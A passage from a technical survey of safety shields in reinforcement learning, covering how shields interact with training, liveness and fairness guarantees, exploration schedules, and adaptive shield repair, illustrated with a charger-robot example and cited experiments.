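Zabounidis and colleagues also found that when an action fails in most places, a network trained without a mask can learn to avoid it even in the few places where the agent needs it. The probability of going downstairs at a staircase fell from about 2% to below 0.01%. A penalty in the charger game might do similar damage. An agent that goes to A first is at B after its ninth move, and penalizing it for proposing A at that point could make it less likely to go from B to A earlier in the trip.

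An agent need not become dependent on its shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter for a drifting car made large corrections early in training and fewer later. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, report that agents can learn to imitate a shield if the designer phases it out slowly.

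Their requirement is unusually close to progress, since the agent must eventually reach a target as well as avoid bad states. But the shield only keeps the target reachable. To guarantee that the agent reaches it, they assume the agent is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. In the charger game, such a shield would never block a move, so the robot could not learn to charge by imitating the shield.

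If the shield stays on permanently, the agent can safely rely on it and may benefit from doing so. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies agents that decide how long to wait between control actions. A safety shield made longer waits possible, so agents without one needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as agents with one.

### Changing the shield after training

An agent's estimate of a move includes the rewards it expects to earn afterwards, and these depend on what the shield allows. Suppose the robot trains while the shield forbids the move from B to A, and the designer then switches to forbidding the move from A to B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates at the charger compare with the true values under the new rule as follows:

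| Move | Learned value | Value under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| C→A | 9.96 | 2.69 |
| C→B | 8.07 | 3.32 |

The robot still prefers to go to A because it expects to earn 3 by continuing to B. The new shield blocks the move to B and sends the robot back to C, so it goes back and forth between A and C without earning anything. Retraining would raise its average to 1/3. In the three-part split, this gap is learning loss because the new shield allows the better policy.

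A robot that trains without a shield spends almost all its time shuttling, so it collects little data about what to do at C. If the designer then adds a cap of 9 and the robot happens to go to B first on each trip, it earns 1.55 per step instead of 1.73.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that adding a safety shield only at deployment can force an agent into suboptimal behaviour. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this effect with their simulated drone. Agents trained without a filter or penalties had an average return of 222.1 with the filter off and 200.2 with it on. Agents trained with the filter reached 214.1, so the filter explains only part of the drop. Agents trained without the filter but penalised for violations recovered much of the difference, with a return of 210.3 when the filter was on. On a real drone, training with the filter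 raised the return by 20% compared with training without a filter or penalties.

The filter also made some drones fly less smoothly. An agent that wasn't trained with the filter may repeatedly try to cross a limit and be pushed back, which makes its movements jerky. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and deploying a policy with the same filter.

The closest measurement for progress shields comes from Anand and colleagues' 383 grid worlds, where trained agents earned less reward as γ increased. They did not retrain the agents under the shield, so their results cannot show how much of the lost reward retraining would have recovered.

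## Can the choice be left to the learner?

A shield can keep the agent in the winning region, where progress remains possible, and leave it to the agent to head for the goal. Suppose a ramp led from site B down to a yard with no charger and no way back up. The shield would block the ramp and allow all six moves of the charger game. It would cause no restriction loss, because the agent could still follow any winning strategy. However, the agent could also shuttle between A and B forever.

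### Keeping the goal within reach

Georgescu and colleagues build a shield of this kind for GR(1) requirements. It replaces an action only if that action would break a safety rule or leave the winning region. They prove that the agent always has an allowed action and that its recurring goals stay achievable, as long as the environment satisfies the designer's assumptions. They also state that liveness is "strictly not enforced".

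Their main concern is an environment that breaks the assumptions. A monitor checks every step, and when it detects a violation, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
2. A synthesis program checks whether the agent can still guarantee its goals under the weaker assumptions.
3. If it can't, the synthesis program produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat the agent. The learning program uses it to weaken the goals, and repeats this if necessary.
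4. The synthesis program computes the new winning region. This contains the current state, so the agent can carry on.

The first test case is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no controller can obey both rules, and the repair limits the first rule to times without methane. The agent is also penalized for switching the pump, for high water and for electricity, whose price changes over time.

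The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It trained in a mine where the assumption held and then ran in one where high water and methane could coincide. An episode complies if it obeys the methane rule and the repaired water rule throughout.

| Controller | Average score in the second mine | Episodes that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
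| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN, shield for the original rules | −747 | 0% |
| DQN, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The learning agent and the fixed controller both always comply, but the agent scores much better. The fixed controller pumps only when it has to, while the agent can pump early when electricity is cheap. In the first mine, their scores were close (−828 and −807), so the agent's freedom helped mainly once methane could stop the pump at high water.

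However, both rules are safety rules. Georgescu and colleagues also formulate a liveness requirement that high water must always eventually clear. The environment could prevent this by never letting the methane disperse, so they assume that the mine is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row. No finite record can refute this assumption, so the monitor can only warn an engineer when the mine has gone a long time without such a methane-free period. The compliance figures do not cover the liveness requirement.

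The second test case is Seaquest, the submarine game from Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments. The submarine must never run out of oxygen and must keep returning to the depths where divers appear. In the evaluation, oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level. An agent with the adaptive shield spent 100% of its steps in the winning region, compared with 71% for an agent with a static shield built for the slower rate and 83% for an agent with no shield. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the agent with the static shield did worse than the unshielded one because it played better and survived its enemies for longer, so it had more time to run low on oxygen.

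Two constrained learning methods, which use no shield but try to keep an estimated cost below a limit, also reached 100%. These percentages don't measure how often the agent reached the divers, and a submarine that waited at the surface would also score 100%. The two experiments are good evidence for repairing a shield and for giving the agent freedom within it, but they don't test whether an agent with this freedom makes progress.

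### What random moves guarantee

An agent that keeps making random moves will make progress in a Büchi game without being forced to. Suppose the game graph has n states, the shield keeps the agent in the winning region, and the agent chooses every allowed move with probability at least ε.

From any state in the region, the agent can force a visit to the goal within n steps by always moving to a lower rank. The shield allows these moves because they stay in the region. At each of its turns, the agent makes such a move with probability at least ε, and at the environment's turns every move lowers the rank. Whatever the environment does, the agent therefore reaches the goal within the next n steps with probability at least εⁿ. The probability that it misses the goal in k such stretches in a row is at most

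(1 − εⁿ)ᵏ,

which tends to zero as k grows. After every history, the agent will thus visit the goal again with probability one, so it visits the goal infinitely often with probability one.

Randomness can do this with almost as much reward as a deadline. In the STARs example, the unshielded robot charged at random and earned 1.93 per step, with an average trip of 51 steps. A cap of 49 allows trips of at most 51 steps and lets the robot earn 1.94. Random charging needs no counter, so an agent that observes only its location avoids the learning difficulties that a hidden counter causes. But about one in 20 of the random robot's trips lasts longer than 150 steps.

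### Reaching a target without seeing the state

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) proves a similar result for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), where the agent cannot observe its exact state. The agent must reach a target once and avoid all bad states. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in given what it has observed. It allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is winning.

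Safety requires a region that the agent never has to leave, and progress also requires every belief support in that region to have a path to the target that stays inside it. Even then, the agent may stay in the region forever without approaching the target. Junges and colleagues therefore require the agent to be fair, as Carr and colleagues also do, and apply fairness to belief supports instead of states. They prove that every fair agent that obeys the shield reaches the target with probability one. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) relies on a similar condition.

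Fairness is a weaker condition than randomness. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (2022) points out that random choices produce every finite sequence of choices again and again, while a fair player can stick to a fixed pattern. Suppose the robot must, infinitely often, leave the charger for the same site twice in a row. A robot that alternates between A and B each time it leaves the charger can be fair at every location and never do this. The designer can prevent this by including in the state which site the robot last left the charger for.

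Carr and colleagues combined the shield with deep reinforcement learning in six grid tasks. Agents with a shield never broke the safety rules during training, while agents without one broke them in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 episodes. When the shield stopped abruptly after 1,000 episodes, agents committed 1,867 violations in total, compared with 27 when it faded out gradually.

Enforcing progress requires a more accurate model than enforcing safety does. Carr and colleagues show that a shield that only avoids bad states still keeps the agent out of them if the model contains transitions that don't exist in reality. A shield that also has to keep a target reachable needs a model with exactly the right transitions, because a false one can make the shield treat the target as reachable when it isn't.

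### How long the agent may take

A fair agent is guaranteed to reach the target, but Carr and colleagues note that there is no upper bound on the number of steps it may take. In a task called Evade, where the agent must get to a goal without meeting another robot, a policy that chose actions at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. Episodes normally ended after 100 steps. The shield often blocked no actions in this task, so it gave the agent little guidance.

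A small example shows that the wait can grow exponentially with distance. Suppose the charger is at the end of a corridor, d moves from the start, and every wrong move takes the robot back to the start. If the robot makes the right move with probability p each time, it needs an average of

(1/pᵈ − 1)/(1 − p)

steps to reach the charger. With p = 1/2, this is about 2,000 steps for a corridor of 10 moves and about 2 million for one of 20. With p = 0.1, even five moves take about 111,000 steps.

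The wait depends on the layout as well as the distance. If a wrong move takes the robot back by only one place, a robot that is equally likely to move forward or back gets through a corridor of 20 moves in 400 steps on average. But a trained agent rarely chooses evenly. If its rewards are at the start of the corridor, it will mostly turn back, and the average wait will again grow exponentially with the corridor's length.

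### When the agent stops exploring

During training, many agents sometimes choose a random action to explore, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. The final exploration rate in the mine experiment was 0.05. At this rate, a charger robot that prefers to shuttle goes to C with probability 0.025 at each work site, so its trips average 41 steps. If the designer switches exploration off after training, the robot never charges again.

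Carr and colleagues describe such a policy in a task called Avoid, where the agent must reach a goal without being caught by other robots. One unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the other robots could not reach. Its average reward was −100, while the best possible was 991. A shield that only preserves the winning region allows this behaviour as long as the goal remains reachable from the corner.

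Junges and colleagues observe that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they choose at random among all actions. This holds for a fixed policy with positive probabilities, but training can push an action's probability towards zero. Whether the agent keeps making progress then depends on how fast that probability falls.

Suppose the robot needs d exploratory moves in a row to reach the charger and makes each of them with probability εₖ during its kth attempt. It succeeds in that attempt with probability εₖᵈ. By the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which concern infinite sequences of random events, it succeeds infinitely often with probability one if the sum

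ε₁ᵈ + ε₂ᵈ + ε₃ᵈ + …

is infinite. If the sum is finite, the robot succeeds only finitely often, again with probability one.

If εₖ = 1/k and the charger is one exploratory move away, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. If the charger is two moves away, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite, so the robot eventually stops charging. The same exploration schedule can therefore guarantee progress on one map and rule it out on another. For a distance of 10 moves, εₖ would have to fall about as slowly as one over the tenth root of k, so after a million attempts the robot would still have to make each exploratory move with probability 0.25.

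Giving each place its own exploration rate, based on how often the robot has visited it, restores the guarantee. The robot explores less and less at the start of the corridor but still explores a lot in places it has rarely visited. In practice this may not help much. If the rate at each place is one over the number of visits, after a million visits to the start the robot has visited the next place about 14 times and the one after that about three times.

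A more practical solution is for the shield to keep a minimum probability for every allowed move, even after training. The agent can then learn freely, and the bound of εⁿ still holds. The naive baseline in the STARs experiments also relied on lasting randomness and rarely visited the goal.

### Requirements that random moves break

Randomness can also replace memory when there are several goals. In an example from *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), the agent has to keep visiting two states. Without randomness, it needs memory to switch between them, but if it chooses each with positive probability every time, it visits both infinitely often with probability one.

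Horn (2009) explains in *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* that Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger identified a class of requirements for which this works, called upward-closed requirements. A requirement is upward-closed if, whenever the agent wins by visiting a certain set of states infinitely often, it also wins by visiting any set that contains it infinitely often. If the agent can win such a game with probability one, it can do so with random choices and no memory. A Büchi objective is upward-closed because visiting other states as well doesn't undo the visits to the goal.

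Co-Büchi objectives do not have this property. If the robot must eventually stop visiting site B, it can do so from any of the three places, so all three are in the winning region and the shield allows every move. But if the robot gives every move a probability of at least ε, then with probability one it visits B infinitely often and violates the objective. Parity objectives can have the same problem, because random moves may keep returning the play to a high odd number.

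Exploring less does not solve this if the robot must also keep charging. The probabilities of going to B must have a finite sum, while those of going to C must have an infinite one. A single exploration rate for all moves cannot meet both conditions, so the robot needs the information that a strategy template provides to treat moves to B differently from moves to C.

*Doubly Fair Parity Games* (Hausmann, Piterman and colleagues, 2023) studies players who must take certain moves infinitely often. In one example, two robots face each other at a gate and each must eventually step aside. The first to step aside lets the other through, so having to try a move can put a robot at a disadvantage. The paper shows how to translate these games into ordinary parity games in polynomial time, so a designer can compute in advance the states from which a fair agent can still win. The robot that must eventually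 stop visiting B cannot win from any state if it has to be fair to every move.

Partial observation makes co-Büchi objectives harder still. According to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), no algorithm can always decide whether an agent can achieve such an objective with probability one. For Büchi objectives, a strategy with exponentially large memory is enough to do so whenever it is possible. The approach of Carr and colleagues might therefore extend to a robot that must keep returning to its charger, but there is no general method for one that must eventually stay away from an area for good.

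### Letting the agent set its own deadline

The designer can leave part of the choice to the agent by setting a generous patience limit. The agent acts freely until the limit, and then the shield takes it to the goal. This is still a deadline shield, but the designer hopes the agent will usually return before the limit.

Whether it does depends on the reward. With the battery wear from the earlier example, trips of 11 steps are best. Under a limit of 101 steps, the agent can learn this and average a reward of 1.45 per step. The designer needs to know only that 101 steps are tolerable, not how much wear reduces the reward. If the agent fails to learn and always stays out until the shield intervenes, its average falls to about −0.56. If wear doesn't reduce the reward, an agent that learns well uses nearly all the time it has, so the designer's limit effectively sets the length of its trips.

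The agent could also announce a deadline of 2 to D steps each time it leaves the charger, and the shield would enforce it. Every choice keeps the robot returning to the charger, so the agent can safely try them all during training.

The announcement adds nothing to a plain deadline of D for an agent that observes the counter, because that agent can already go home early. It does help an agent that observes only its location. Under a cap of 4, such an agent earns at most 1.33 per step. If it can choose a cap of 3 as it leaves the charger, it earns 1.40, the same as an agent that observes the counter.

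With STARs, the agent could choose the enforcement parameter γ instead. Anand and colleagues give this control to a human operator, but the formula also allows a learner to use it. The designer would have to set a lower limit for γ. With θ = 0.1 and a lower limit of 0.01, no trip in the charger game could exceed 902 steps, however the agent varied γ. A lower γ generally means more reward in this game, so an agent that picked one value permanently would tend towards the lower limit. An agent that could change γ at every step might do better by keeping it low while working and raising it sharply to return. It would have to observe the shield's counters to learn this.

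### What the agent cannot decide

In each of these schemes, the designer still sets a limit, either D or the lowest γ. A sure guarantee requires some such limit. The shield must eventually end every absence, even if the agent has good reason to continue, because otherwise it would allow the endless shuttle. If the agent has finitely many options at each step, König's lemma then implies that after every history there is a deadline by which the absence must end.

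The designer can avoid choosing a number by letting the agent set its own deadline. Each time it leaves the charger, the agent could name any whole number, however large, and the shield would enforce it. Every absence would end, so the robot would be certain to keep charging. But the shield would need unlimited memory, and the agent could not extend a deadline after announcing it. If longer absences always earned more reward, the agent would also have no best number to choose.

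An almost-sure guarantee removes the deadline but restricts the agent's probabilities, for example by keeping its chance of charging at or above a minimum ε. The designer could let this minimum fall over time, but only slowly enough that the sum of the minimums over all steps stays infinite. Without a minimum, the agent could reduce its chance of charging so fast that it eventually stopped charging, even if that chance never reached zero.
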